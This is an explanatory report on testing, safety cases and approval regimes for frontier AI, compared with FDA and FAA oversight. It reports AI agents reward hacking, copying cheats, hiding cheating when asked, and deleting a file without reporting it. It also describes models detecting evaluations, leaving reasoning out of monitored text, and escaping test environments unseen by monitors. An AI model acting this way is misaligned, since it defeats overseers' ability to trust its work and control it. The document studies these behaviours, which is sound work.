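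Failures can spread from one AI agent to another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested this with 20,111 agents running on six frontier models. Reward hacking here means cheating on a task to pass an automated check. When agents were told that work passing the visible tests would count, a third cheated in the first round, before they had any earlier work to copy. After seeing a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Most agents copied the cheat even when it was labelled as rejected.

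A large number of tests provides weaker evidence when their results are correlated. Statisticians adjust for this by dividing the number of tests by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the size of each group of tests and r is the correlation between results within a group. If a developer runs 3 million tests in groups of 256 and the correlation is 0.1, the divisor is 26.5, so the tests count as only about 113,000 independent ones. With no failures, they would support a limit of roughly 1 in 38,000 instead of 1 in a million.

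Updating a model also weakens the evidence collected on earlier versions, and nobody has a reliable way to calculate by how much. A company that updates its model every month would need to collect a new set of 3 million conversations each month, or argue that the change was too small to matter.

Models may also behave differently when they detect a test. In one set of tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96% of runs, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). This doesn't prove that the model changed its behaviour. In the car industry, American authorities revealed in 2015 that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to recognise a laboratory emissions test and pollute less during it. On the road, some emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. The EU has since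 added tests on ordinary roads. The nearest equivalent for AI is to examine records of real use, with protections for users' privacy.

### How often models cheat

Gray Swan also measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The test has 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments, and the company runs each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one scenario, an agent assigned to free disk space deleted a large file that another team was still using and didn't report it. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

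Differences that large help people choose between models, but they are much less useful for showing that a model meets a strict limit. Even a model that never cheated in 25 independent scenarios could have a true cheating rate of about 11%, and running the same scenario five times adds little information about situations the test left out.

Cheating can also spoil tests of ability. In *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), researchers at the security company Dreadnode gave 22 frontier models a set of hacking tasks and examined 1,518 records of their work. The average pass rate fell from 41.5% to 26.1% after the researchers removed passes that involved cheating, such as finding a published solution online. A strongly worded instruction not to cheat reduced the share of runs with cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, though four models cheated more after a warning. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every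 frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that AISI found something similar with five models, most of which would not admit to cheating when asked.

Cheating on a hacking test tends to exaggerate a model's skill, which may make a developer too cautious, but on a test of whether a model follows safety rules, cheating could hide a danger. A capability threshold such as "solves 60% of the tasks" is unreliable unless someone reads the records to see how the model solved them.

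### A statistical certificate for neural networks

*Bounding the Black Box* proposes a pass-or-fail test that regulators could use. The test works best for a classifier, a network that sorts inputs into categories such as "pedestrian" and "no pedestrian".

1. A public authority fixes the highest acceptable failure rate and the range of variation the network must cope with, such as glare on a camera lens.
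2. The developer takes an image that the network classifies correctly and makes many copies with random changes within that range. For each copy, it records how confident the network is in the most likely wrong answer.
3. If these scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), the developer uses the curve to estimate how often the wrong answer would win. If they don't, it first tries a mathematical transformation to make them fit.
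4. The developer repeats this for many images, averages the results and adds a margin for sampling error. The network passes if the total is below the limit.

One advantage is that the authority makes the value judgement in public before testing starts. Another is that an outside laboratory can repeat the test without access to the network's internal workings. The proposal's example is an emergency braking system with a limit of one failure in a billion hours, divided among glare, scratches on the lens and electronic noise.

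But that limit looks far out of reach. The margin in step 4 comes from Hoeffding's inequality. To estimate a rate to within a margin t, with a chance α of being wrong, the developer needs about ln(1/α) ÷ 2t² images. For a margin of one in a billion and 99% confidence, the developer needs ln(100) ÷ (2 × 10⁻¹⁸), or about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ images. A computer that checked a million images a second would need about 73,000 years. For a margin of 1 in 1,000, the same formula gives 2.3 million images, which a company could manage.

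The bell curve is also unreliable at very low rates. A one-in-a-billion result lies about six standard deviations from the average, and a sample of 1,000 will rarely contain anything beyond four, so the developer would be assuming the curve's shape where it has no data. In one check on a language model, the method estimated that the model would withstand 94.44% of random typing errors, and the true figure was 94.61%. The estimate was close, but its error of 0.17 percentage points is 1.7 million times as large as a one-in-a-billion rate.

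The method also assumes that disturbances are random, so it doesn't cover deliberate attacks. Language models' scores often fail the test for a normal distribution, and when they do, the formal guarantee no longer holds. An open-ended answer, unlike a category, also has no single "most likely wrong answer" to measure. The method could probably certify that one component of a frontier system, such as a filter that sorts requests into "allow" and "block", meets a moderate failure rate under ordinary variations in wording, but it can't certify the whole model against criminals.

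### Estimating risk with experts

When testing alone can't show that the limit is met, analysts can break a harm into steps and estimate each one. SaferAI researchers published nine such risk models of AI-assisted cyberattacks in December 2025. They asked experts, and language models standing in for experts, to estimate from an AI model's test scores how many attackers there would be, how often they would attack, how likely they would be to succeed and how much damage they would do. The researchers then combined these estimates in many thousands of simulations to produce a range of results.

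A simplified version with invented figures multiplies four numbers. If 100 groups each make four attempts a year, 2% of attempts succeed and each success costs $5 million, the expected damage is $40 million a year. If a new model raises the first three numbers to 150 groups, six attempts and a 3% success rate, the expected damage rises to $135 million a year, so the model's marginal risk is $95 million a year.

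The uncertainties multiply too. If each of the four estimates could be three times too high or too low, and all err in the same direction, the answer could be 81 (3⁴) times too high or too low. If the errors are independent, a typical error is closer to a factor of nine. For experts who read the same reports and share the same assumptions, the error is probably between these two figures.

Experts' risk estimates may also reflect their employers' interests. After the space shuttle *Challenger* broke up in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman found that NASA's managers, who wanted to keep flying, put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while some of its engineers said 1 in 100. The fleet eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights, a rate more than 1,000 times the managers' estimate.

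This kind of modelling is still worth doing because it shows which estimate matters most, so a developer can collect evidence on that one first. It also lets outsiders challenge a particular number instead of a general impression. Analysts can test the experts on events that happen every year, such as ransomware attacks, before relying on them for events that have never happened. An expert whose 90% ranges contain the right answer only half the time is too overconfident to rely on for estimates of extinction risk.

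### Safety cases and the monitors they depend on

A safety case combines different kinds of evidence to support a main claim, for example that an AI agent has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance a year of causing a serious security breach. It divides that claim into smaller ones that would together make it true, such as that the agent can't leave its test environment and that a monitor would catch it trying. Each smaller claim needs its own evidence. In a 2024 paper, Joshua Clymer and colleagues described four main types of argument that an AI system is safe: it is incapable of causing the harm, its controls would prevent the harm, it can be trusted not to cause harm although it could, or credible AI advisers judge it safe.

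The first argument is the simplest, but it stops working once a model is capable enough. The developer of a model like Astra has to argue mainly from its controls, many of which depend on monitoring. Typically, a second AI system reads the agent's actions and its "chain of thought", the text in which the agent works through a problem. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki, 2026), a study by an OpenAI team, calls the ability to monitor agents a core pillar of the company's safety cases.

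Frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports from AISI's pre-release tests that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are declining, some faster than AISI had expected. 凤凰网 gives several of the figures.

- GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems without writing down any reasoning that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. For earlier models, the limit was about six minutes. A monitor that reads the chain of thought learns nothing from reasoning the model doesn't write.
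- Recent models are better at leaving specified content out of their written reasoning when researchers tell them to. They still struggle to keep it up over tens of thousands of words, and AISI has no data on how often they do this in ordinary use.
- In the weakest simulated test environment, 45% of Claude Mythos 5.2's attempts to get out succeeded without alerting a monitor that could see only its actions. The figure for earlier models was below 15%.

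The last result excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused to try to escape. When those are included, the model escaped unnoticed in about 16% of runs. AISI had told the model to escape and was using a version with its safeguards turned off. The monitor also caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps. AISI concludes that monitoring is still useful but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

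Developers should be careful about multiplying the failure rates of separate layers of protection. If a sealed environment stops 99% of escape attempts and a monitor catches 90%, the combined failure rate is 1 in 1,000 only if the two fail independently. A model skilled enough to get out of the environment is probably also better than average at avoiding the monitor. Butler and Finelli raised the same objection to redundant software, but a model might also look for a weakness that both layers share.

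Evidence about monitoring can go out of date quickly. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* presented the models' lack of control over their written reasoning as reassuring for safety. By November, OpenAI's researchers expected that reasoning to become harder to monitor as models grew more intelligent. A safety case that relied on the March result should therefore have specified a date or test score at which the developer had to replace it.

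The whole argument could also be wrong. Suppose a safety case puts the yearly risk of a disaster at 1 in a million, but there is a 1% chance of a serious mistake in the reasoning, in which case the risk is 1 in 100. The overall risk is then about 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000, and almost all of it comes from the possible mistake. Making the original estimate more precise would hardly help, so it would be better to pay a separate team to look for the mistake.

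Such mistakes have killed people. In 2006, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 on board. The aircraft had a safety case, but in an official review, the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave found it full of errors and said that the people who wrote it had assumed from the start that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades. AI companies that write a safety case for a model they already plan to sell will also be tempted to assume that it is safe.

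### Producing evidence before auditing it

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, thinks the many proposals to have outside auditors check developers' safety claims get the order wrong. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that companies' current claims about losing control of AI are too vague for anyone to confirm or refute. Nobody has a settled way to measure whether a model would try to undermine human control, and a model may do well on a test of this because its training taught it to pass such tests. An auditor could find that a company's statements match its records and still learn little about the risk.

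Cotra wants companies and outside investigators to produce much more concrete evidence first, by forming hypotheses and finding ways to test them, as scientists do. She also wants them to publish as much of that evidence as possible, so that competitors could try the same methods on their own models and outside scientists could draw their own conclusions. Readers could also tell whether an evaluator had been thorough or gone easy on a client. She accepts that some details will have to stay private. METR, for instance, described its methods in its report on the Hugging Face break-in but left out the prompts it had used.

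Full publication can cause other problems. Gray Swan keeps its test questions private so that developers can't train models on them, and a detailed account of how an agent got past a monitor might help another agent do the same. These are reasons to delay or edit some material, but a company could use them to hide almost anything. Someone independent of the company should probably decide what to leave out.

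Cotra's order may also be too strict. The FDA's rule for diabetes drugs set a limit while the evidence on heart risk was still poor, and the rule made companies run the trials. A government could likewise require AI developers to estimate a particular risk and publish their evidence, even if the first estimates were crude. That would fit her main point, because the government would require evidence before treating anyone's claim as verified.

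A regulator and a formal approval process don't guarantee good evidence, as medicine shows. Lunde (2026) examined 1,357 AI-enabled medical devices that the FDA had cleared or approved by December 2025. Only 34 were linked to a registered prospective trial (one that follows patients forward in time), and 12 of those had posted results. Three devices had been evaluated on outcomes that matter directly to patients, such as death, illness or hospital readmission.

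Some of the rest may not have needed such a trial. Software that measures the size of an organ on a scan can be checked against a radiologist's measurement, and its effect on deaths would be too small to detect. Companies may also hold test results that they never registered or published. But these reasons are unlikely to explain all of the more than 1,300 devices. Lunde blames weak financial incentives, the difficulty of running trials in several hospitals, and a route to clearance based on similarity to a device already on the market. That earlier device may never have been tested on patient outcomes either.

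## Deciding who may permit a release

Evidence of danger protects people only if somebody can refuse a release because of it. In the US, the FDA can refuse a new drug and the FAA can refuse a new aircraft, though the FAA lets manufacturers do much of the checking. For a frontier model, the decision rests mainly with the company that wants to sell it. Since June 2026 the US government has also kept some models off the market, without a law defining when it may do so.

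### How the FDA gained the power to refuse

Before 1938, an American company could sell a new medicine without showing that it was safe. In 1937, the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee sold a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an early drug against bacterial infections. The company's chemist had dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poisonous chemical related to antifreeze. The company tested the mixture for flavour, appearance and smell, but not for toxicity. More than 100 people died, many of them children.

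The FDA had legal grounds to seize the medicine only because Massengill had called it an "elixir", which implied that it contained alcohol, when it contained none. Congress responded with the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938, which required companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. But the FDA normally had only 60 days to object, and if it did nothing, the company could start selling the drug.

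This default nearly let thalidomide into American pharmacies. The sedative had been on sale in West Germany since 1957, and in 1960 the Merrell company applied to sell it in the US. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, thought the evidence of safety was poor and kept asking for more. Each request restarted the 60-day clock. In November 1961, doctors linked the drug to severe limb defects in babies whose mothers had taken it while pregnant. It harmed more than 10,000 children worldwide. The 17 known US cases occurred partly because Merrell had already given the drug to more than 1,000 American doctors to try on patients.

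In 1962, Congress required companies to prove that a drug is effective as well as safe, and to wait for the FDA's explicit approval. Requiring proof of efficacy would not have stopped thalidomide, which was an effective sedative. (The FDA approved it in 1998 for a complication of leprosy, with strict controls to prevent its use in pregnancy.) Requiring explicit approval dealt more directly with what had nearly gone wrong, because the FDA's silence no longer counted as approval. But when the FDA applied the efficacy rule to about 3,400 products it had allowed onto the market since 1938, it found that roughly 1,000 lacked good evidence that they worked.

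### Delegated approval and the 737 MAX

An aircraft maker needs the FAA's approval for a new design, for the factory that builds it and for each finished aircraft. The FDA and the FAA both rely on tests that the company runs and pays for, but they differ mainly in who checks them. FDA staff analyse a drug company's data themselves, whereas the FAA authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to approve parts of the design on its behalf.

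The FAA delegates this work because it has too few engineers. In 2019, its acting head told the Senate that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion to do everything itself. A manufacturer's engineers also tend to know a new system better than a visiting inspector. Under this arrangement, scheduled US airlines went more than nine years, from February 2009 to April 2018, without a passenger dying in a crash.

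The certification of the Boeing 737 MAX shows how delegation can fail. By November 2016, the FAA had handed Boeing responsibility for 79 of the aircraft's 91 certification plans, according to the US Transportation Department's inspector general. About 45 FAA staff oversaw some 1,500 Boeing employees with delegated powers. That year, Boeing changed MCAS, the control system later involved in both crashes, to let it move part of the tail about four times as far. Some FAA test pilots knew about the change, but key engineers responsible for certifying the aircraft did not. In a company survey, 39% of responding Boeing employees with delegated powers said they had perceived undue pressure. In a 2021 settlement, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS.

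Congress kept delegation but tightened it in December 2020. The FAA must now approve each person who does delegated work, and it must review certain critical features itself before delegating them. Keeping delegation under tighter rules seems reasonable, since the FAA could not have hired 10,000 engineers quickly. Delegation depends on the regulator knowing enough to choose which decisions to keep, and on the company reporting changes that affect those decisions.

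An AI regulator would start in a weaker position than the FAA. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government body that evaluates frontier models, has a budget of $15 million. *Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026) considers this too little to assess models systematically.

### Laws in force in December 2026

| Law | Status | Main duties | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Publish and follow a safety framework; publish a report with each new frontier model; tell the state about risks from internal use | Attorney general; up to $1 million per violation |
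| New York's RAISE Act | Signed in December 2025; due to take effect on 1 January 2027 | Similar, with a new state office to oversee developers | Attorney general; up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones |
| EU AI Act, for models with systemic risk | Duties since August 2025; enforcement powers since August 2026; older models have until August 2027 | Evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents | European Commission; up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

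None of these laws requires a developer to get permission before releasing a model. New York's legislature voted to ban the release of a model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", but dropped the ban in amendments agreed with the governor. California can penalise a company for breaking its own safety framework, but it can't reject a framework for being too lax.

The EU comes closest to having the powers of a product-safety regulator. The Commission can require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model already on the market. A developer must notify the Commission when its model crosses the computing threshold, and its framework must justify the risks it accepts. But the developer does not have to wait for the Commission to respond before releasing the model. The EU is stricter about many medical devices, which need a certificate from an outside body before sale.

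A developer with $50 billion in annual revenue could be fined up to $1.5 billion in Europe, compared with $1 million for a single violation in California. Even the larger fine might not deter a company that expects to earn more by releasing first.

Other states are following. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* mentions a frontier safety bill that passed in Illinois, and *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), counts three states with laws that require safety frameworks. ARI objects that these laws do not guarantee that a framework is adequate.

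### Voluntary review in Washington

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which invites developers to show the government their most capable models before launch. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) reports that national security agencies get early access to models with strong hacking abilities but have no authority to approve or block them. The order explicitly does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

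Ten days later, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which ended public access to them. Fable 5 had been on general release for three days. Sexton reports that another company had found a way round the model's safeguards and alerted officials who had not taken part in the earlier evaluations. The government later lifted the controls without explaining what had made the model safe. Members of Congress from both parties asked for details of the department's legal authority, technical evaluations and criteria (Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo, *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls*, 2026).

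On 26 June, OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners at the government's request, and on 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch. The government finished a fuller framework in August and kept it secret. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, concludes that the arrangement is voluntary in name only. The think tank has long criticized the president, but ARI also says the administration regularly prevents releases on unspecified criteria.

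This gives the government a real veto with few of the features that make the FDA's veto tolerable. A drug company knows what it has to prove, and it can challenge a refusal in court. If nobody publishes the tests for AI models, a company can't tell which one it failed, and the public can't tell whether officials blocked a model because it was dangerous or because they disliked its maker. The Center for American Progress concedes that acting against Mythos may have been legitimate. A government probably needs some way to stop a dangerous model, which is a good reason to write the power into law.

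The White House has instead sought promises. In September, six companies accepted commitments on internal controls and outside audits that Trump called "morally binding". Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* found no mechanism to enforce them. The companies have since agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards for safety controls by 31 January 2027. But the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, so they could report too late to prevent a launch.

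### Who would decide under the main proposals

The idea of an FDA for AI is older than today's frontier models. In *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017), the lawyer Andrew Tutt proposed a federal agency that would sort algorithms by risk and require the most dangerous to be approved before sale. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, also drew on the FDA in *Safe before sale* (2023). It recommended several approval points during a model's development, with the burden of proof on the developer. But in *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who has studied the FDA's history, and Carson Ezell warned that simply copying drug approval would suit AI badly, because the product is hard to define, the harms are deeply uncertain and many companies shape how a model behaves.

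Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research helped make modern AI possible, called for FDA-style approval of AI in October 2026 (Shibu, *He Helped Create Modern AI*, 2026). He said that the work needed to convince the FDA costs about a billion dollars, and that he wants at least a comparable requirement for AI (凤凰网, *AI教父”辛顿提议AI行业建立FDA式审批机制*, 2026). He wants to move the burden of proof to developers, who would need an independent assessment before release, but he does not want AI development to stop. 虎嗅网's *Hinton最新访谈* (2026) has a longer account of the interview.

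Anthropic's plan is closer to aviation, because developers would do most of the testing and outsiders would check it. The *Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, 2026) would apply to developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ calculations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion on research and development. They would have to test for dangers from biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and automated AI research. An independent evaluator would then publish a review of the developer's risk report. The framework offers lawmakers several ways to block or deter dangerous releases, including fines, bans on further releases and lawsuits.

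ARI would give the government a larger role. A regulator would set minimum standards, and federal examiners would test models and inspect safety practices. Private firms could help later, but only the government could decide whether a developer's framework was adequate. Third Way, a centrist think tank, wants mandatory vetting and proposes two versions. In one, CAISI decides, and the other relies on licensed private auditors.

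| System or proposal | Who sets the limit | Who tests | Who can block | Who pays for the testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA drug approval | FDA, mostly case by case | Company; FDA staff check the data | FDA | Company, which also pays a review fee |
| FAA certification | FAA | Manufacturer, including staff who act for the FAA | FAA | Manufacturer |
| Hinton | Regulator | Developer, with an independent assessment | Regulator | Developer |
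| Anthropic | Law lists the dangers; developer and evaluator judge whether the risk is significant | Developer, then independent evaluator | Agency, or a court at the agency's request | Developer, with public or pooled industry money as an option for evaluators |
| ARI | Government | Federal examiners, later with private firms | Government, subject to the courts | Government at first |
| Third Way, public version | CAISI | CAISI | CAISI | Taxpayers |
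| Third Way, private version | Government standards | Licensed auditors | Auditors, or the Commerce Secretary acting on their reports | Developers |

Some industry proposals would give government less control over the final decision. OpenAI's plan includes an outside evaluator that cannot block a release. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, has proposed an industry standards body. A similar body, FINRA, already oversees American stockbrokers. It is funded by the industry and can fine or expel its members. But it answers to a federal regulator, and brokers generally must belong to it to do business with the public. An AI standards body that companies were free to leave would be much weaker.

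Several bills in Congress go further. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the three main ones would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a licence before release. The SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards. None of the three would override stronger state laws, but a Senate draft from September would, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

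The idea has also appeared in proposed US legislation, none of which Congress has passed. A September 2025 bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would have kept advanced models off the market until they met safety criteria in an Energy Department programme, according to Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025). On 4 December 2026, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on extreme risks, published its own text, the *AI Threat Prevention Act*. The Act would require independent safety testing before companies use or deploy the systems it covers, and would ban the most dangerous ones.

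### A veto that depends on someone else's finding

An agency may have the power to block a release but be able to use it only in limited cases. One safeguard Anthropic suggests against overreach would bar the agency from acting on its own assessment of risk. It could act only if a company had skipped a required report, the evaluation was inadequate, or the developer or evaluator had itself found a significant risk of catastrophe.

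Suppose a developer and an evaluator both rate a model's risk as low, but a government scientist finds a serious mistake in the report and concludes that the model could help someone make a biological weapon. Under this option, the agency could not block the model on the scientist's judgement. It would have to show that the evaluator was unqualified, had a conflict of interest or had too little time or access. The FDA can act on its own reviewers' judgement. Kelsey held up thalidomide because she was not satisfied with the evidence, even though the company was.

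Anthropic has a fair reason for wanting the safeguard, since one of its models was taken off the market in June under a power with no published criteria. It might be better to let the agency disagree with the evaluator but require it to publish its reasons and defend them quickly in court. Anthropic's framework also lists court enforcement as an option, and lawmakers could adopt it without the other restriction. The company has reportedly moved towards a narrower power. Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) describes an October draft that would limit government action to imminent, catastrophic risks.

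### Who pays the evaluator

An evaluator that depends on a developer for its next contract has a reason to be lenient. Sexton worries that private auditors could become rubber stamps, and Anthropic's framework warns of "evaluator shopping", in which companies look for the least demanding evaluator.

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests how much this matters. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and the auditors often reported figures just below the legal limit. In a 2013 study, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the regulator to change the rules for a random selection of factories. The regulator assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other staff repeat some of the measurements. The auditors became about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the limit,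 and the factories polluted less.

Repeat measurements would be less informative for AI, because judging whether an AI agent might escape human control is harder than measuring smoke from a chimney. But assigning auditors at random and paying them centrally would be easy to copy. Anthropic suggests both as options, and under ARI's plan the government would eventually assign one of two private firms to examine each type of risk. The FRONTIER Act would require a congressional watchdog to report every year on whether auditors remain independent of the companies, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*.

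A sensible arrangement would combine parts of several plans. Developers would pay a levy, a public agency would choose the evaluators and decide whether a model could be released, and a court would review any refusal. The agency would also need to test some models itself. Otherwise it would soon be relying on people who knew more than it did, as the FAA was with MCAS.

### The cost of delay

Critics of the FDA argue that patients die waiting for useful drugs. In 1973, the economist Sam Peltzman found that the number of new drugs had fallen from about 40 a year before the 1962 law to about 16 a year afterwards, with no clear improvement in their quality. The law probably explains only part of the decline, which began before 1962 and also occurred in other countries. Officials still have a reason to be too cautious, because a drug that kills patients leads to hearings and headlines, while few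 people can identify the patients an earlier approval would have saved.

The same could happen with AI. Suppose a model would save 12,000 more lives a year than its predecessor, mainly by speeding up medical research. Delaying its release by three months for a review would then result in 3,000 more deaths. If the model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster that kills 10 million people, and the review would prevent half of such disasters, the review would save an expected 5,000 lives, which is more than the delay would lose. If the chance is 1 in 10,000, the review would save only an expected 500 lives and do more harm than good.

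Regulators can reduce delays by varying the rules for different products and users. After protests by AIDS activists in the late 1980s, the FDA created faster routes for drugs against serious diseases. The think tank Third Way proposes giving trusted defenders of critical infrastructure access to a new model before the public gets it. Regulators could also give most models that are only slightly better than their predecessors a short check, and keep the long review for large jumps in capability.

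### Whether Amodei's two positions fit together

In an essay, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that the government should be able to block dangerous AI models and should approve drugs faster. A critic could fairly ask why government review would work well for AI if it is too slow for drugs.

The two positions are consistent if a rule's strictness should depend on what could go wrong. In a 2019 paper, Leah Isakov, Andrew Lo and Vahid Montazerhodjat estimated how much risk of approving a useless drug the FDA should accept. The usual standard gives a drug that does nothing about a 2.5% chance of passing a trial. They put the best figure at around 25% for pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly, and below 2.5% for prostate cancer, which is usually less deadly. Unlike victims of an attack, dying patients also choose to take the risk of an unproven drug.

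More effective drugs can also have shorter trials. Amodei argued in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* that much of the delay comes from testing drugs that barely work, since researchers need many patients to detect a small benefit. A much smaller trial can show that a drug works if it cures most patients. More capable AI models, by contrast, tend to need longer testing, because they can do more kinds of damage and are harder to monitor.

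Amodei's positions on drug approval and AI regulation conflict if the case for faster drug approval is that regulators are too cautious by nature, because an AI regulator would face the same pressure to avoid visible disasters and ignore invisible losses. The framework from his company, Anthropic, partly avoids this conflict because its oversight would be much weaker than the FDA's, and developers would not generally have to wait for an agency's approval. That makes Amodei's views more consistent, but it also means that the framework offers less protection than a comparison with medicine might suggest.

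### Protection for established companies

Requiring approval can protect companies large enough to afford it from competition. In a 1990 study of the drug industry, Lacy Glenn Thomas found that FDA regulation had sharply reduced research productivity at small American firms. Large firms suffered less, and they gained sales because they had fewer competitors. If approval for an AI model cost a billion dollars, only a handful of companies could apply.

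The current proposals try to avoid this by exempting smaller developers. ARI's proposal would cover only companies that have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year and have trained, or begun training, a model with at least 10²⁶ calculations. A start-up that adapts someone else's model would normally be exempt. But a small company could one day train a dangerous model cheaply, so Anthropic and ARI expect to add a threshold based on capability. A start-up with a dangerous model would then face the full cost, and publicly funding its evaluation would be fairer than exempting it.

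Large developers are also helping to write the rules, and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have each published a plan for federal legislation. Their technical knowledge is useful, and Anthropic's plan would impose real duties on Anthropic. But a legislature should expect each company to prefer rules it already meets.

### Approval without a clear endpoint

A drug trial has an endpoint, such as survival after five years, that the company and the FDA can agree on before the trial begins. Nobody has an equivalent for a general-purpose model. This is probably the most serious practical objection to FDA-style approval, because a regulator that can't define success could delay a model forever or approve everything.

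The FDA's history suggests that a regulator can start work before good tests exist. Congress gave the agency its first veto over new drugs in 1938, ten years before British researchers published their trial of streptomycin for tuberculosis, which many people regard as the first modern randomised trial. Early reviewers had to work with crude evidence, but their power to refuse a drug gave companies a reason to produce better evidence. An AI regulator could begin with narrow questions, such as whether outside experts can get a model to help with a known biological weapon, and add others as the tests improve.

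But substitute endpoints can mislead. In 2021, the FDA approved the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab because it cleared a protein from the brain, although the agency's advisers were not convinced that it helped patients. The manufacturer discontinued the drug in 2024. Hacking scores and refusal rates are similar substitutes, so approval of an AI system should probably expire unless the developer shows that the tests still predict what happens in use.

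### Models that companies use before release

An approval required only at release would come too late for some of the worst risks. Developers use new models internally for weeks or months before release, often to write code and do research. During that time, a model can escape control or help a thief steal its weights, before anyone applies for approval.

Drug law deals with a similar problem by requiring permission before the first human trial. ARI's plan covers models that developers use only internally, and the SAFE AI Act would require testing before internal or external deployment. Hashim and colleagues note that most of the bill's measures would not take effect for 18 months, which is a long time when companies release new models every few months.

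A single training run can produce hundreds of versions of a model, too many for a regulator to approve each one. It would be more practical to approve the conditions in which a company trains and uses its models, including the containment, the monitoring and the people who can stop a run. Governments similarly inspect and license laboratories that handle dangerous viruses rather than approving each dish of cells.

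### Competition abroad

If American developers have to wait for approval and foreign ones do not, countries with weaker safeguards could take the lead. How much this matters depends on the length of the review and the size of the American lead. A 30-day review would leave most of a six-month lead intact. A two-year review would be self-defeating, because developers abroad would release the same capabilities to the public first.

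Approval rules don't have to favour foreign companies in the home market. The FDA holds Swiss and American drugs to the same standard, and a US licensing law could cover any developer that sells a model to Americans. The law could not stop people from downloading a model that a foreign company had published, or protect an American hospital from a criminal abroad who used one. These limits are a stronger reason to seek agreements with other governments than to leave domestic models unchecked, since domestic models are the most capable and a stolen copy would help foreign rivals too.

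Approval can also help a company sell abroad. Many countries accept much of the FAA's work when they certify an American aircraft, which saves Boeing from repeating every test. But after the 737 MAX crashes, European regulators insisted on their own review before letting the aircraft fly again. A trusted AI regulator could give American developers a similar advantage.

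## Stopping, pausing and withdrawing

A regulator approves a product on the evidence available at the time, and later evidence may be less favorable. People in medicine and aviation therefore decide in advance who will monitor for harm, what they will count and who can order a stop. OpenAI halted some of its most advanced work twice between July and October 2026, but its own staff decided both when to stop and when to restart.

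### Who can stop a trial

In most large trials, neither the patients nor their doctors know who is getting the drug. A data monitoring committee, usually a handful of outside doctors and statisticians, therefore has to check whether one group is dying faster than the other. At set intervals, an independent statistician shows the committee the results for each group. The company normally sees only combined figures. If its staff knew the drug seemed to be working, they might alter the trial to make it look better, or the news might leak and patients might refuse the placebo.

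The committee follows a charter, which lists the meetings, the outcomes it will compare and the statistical boundaries for stopping. It can recommend that the trial continue, change or stop. The company makes the formal decision, but if it ignored a warning, it would have to explain why to ethics committees and the FDA.

The FDA can also impose a clinical hold on its own at any point in a trial, for instance because participants face an unreasonable risk or because the company has supplied too little information to judge the risk. The agency must explain the hold in writing within 30 days. Once the company has answered every objection, the FDA has 30 days to reply, and the trial stays stopped until the agency agrees to restart it.

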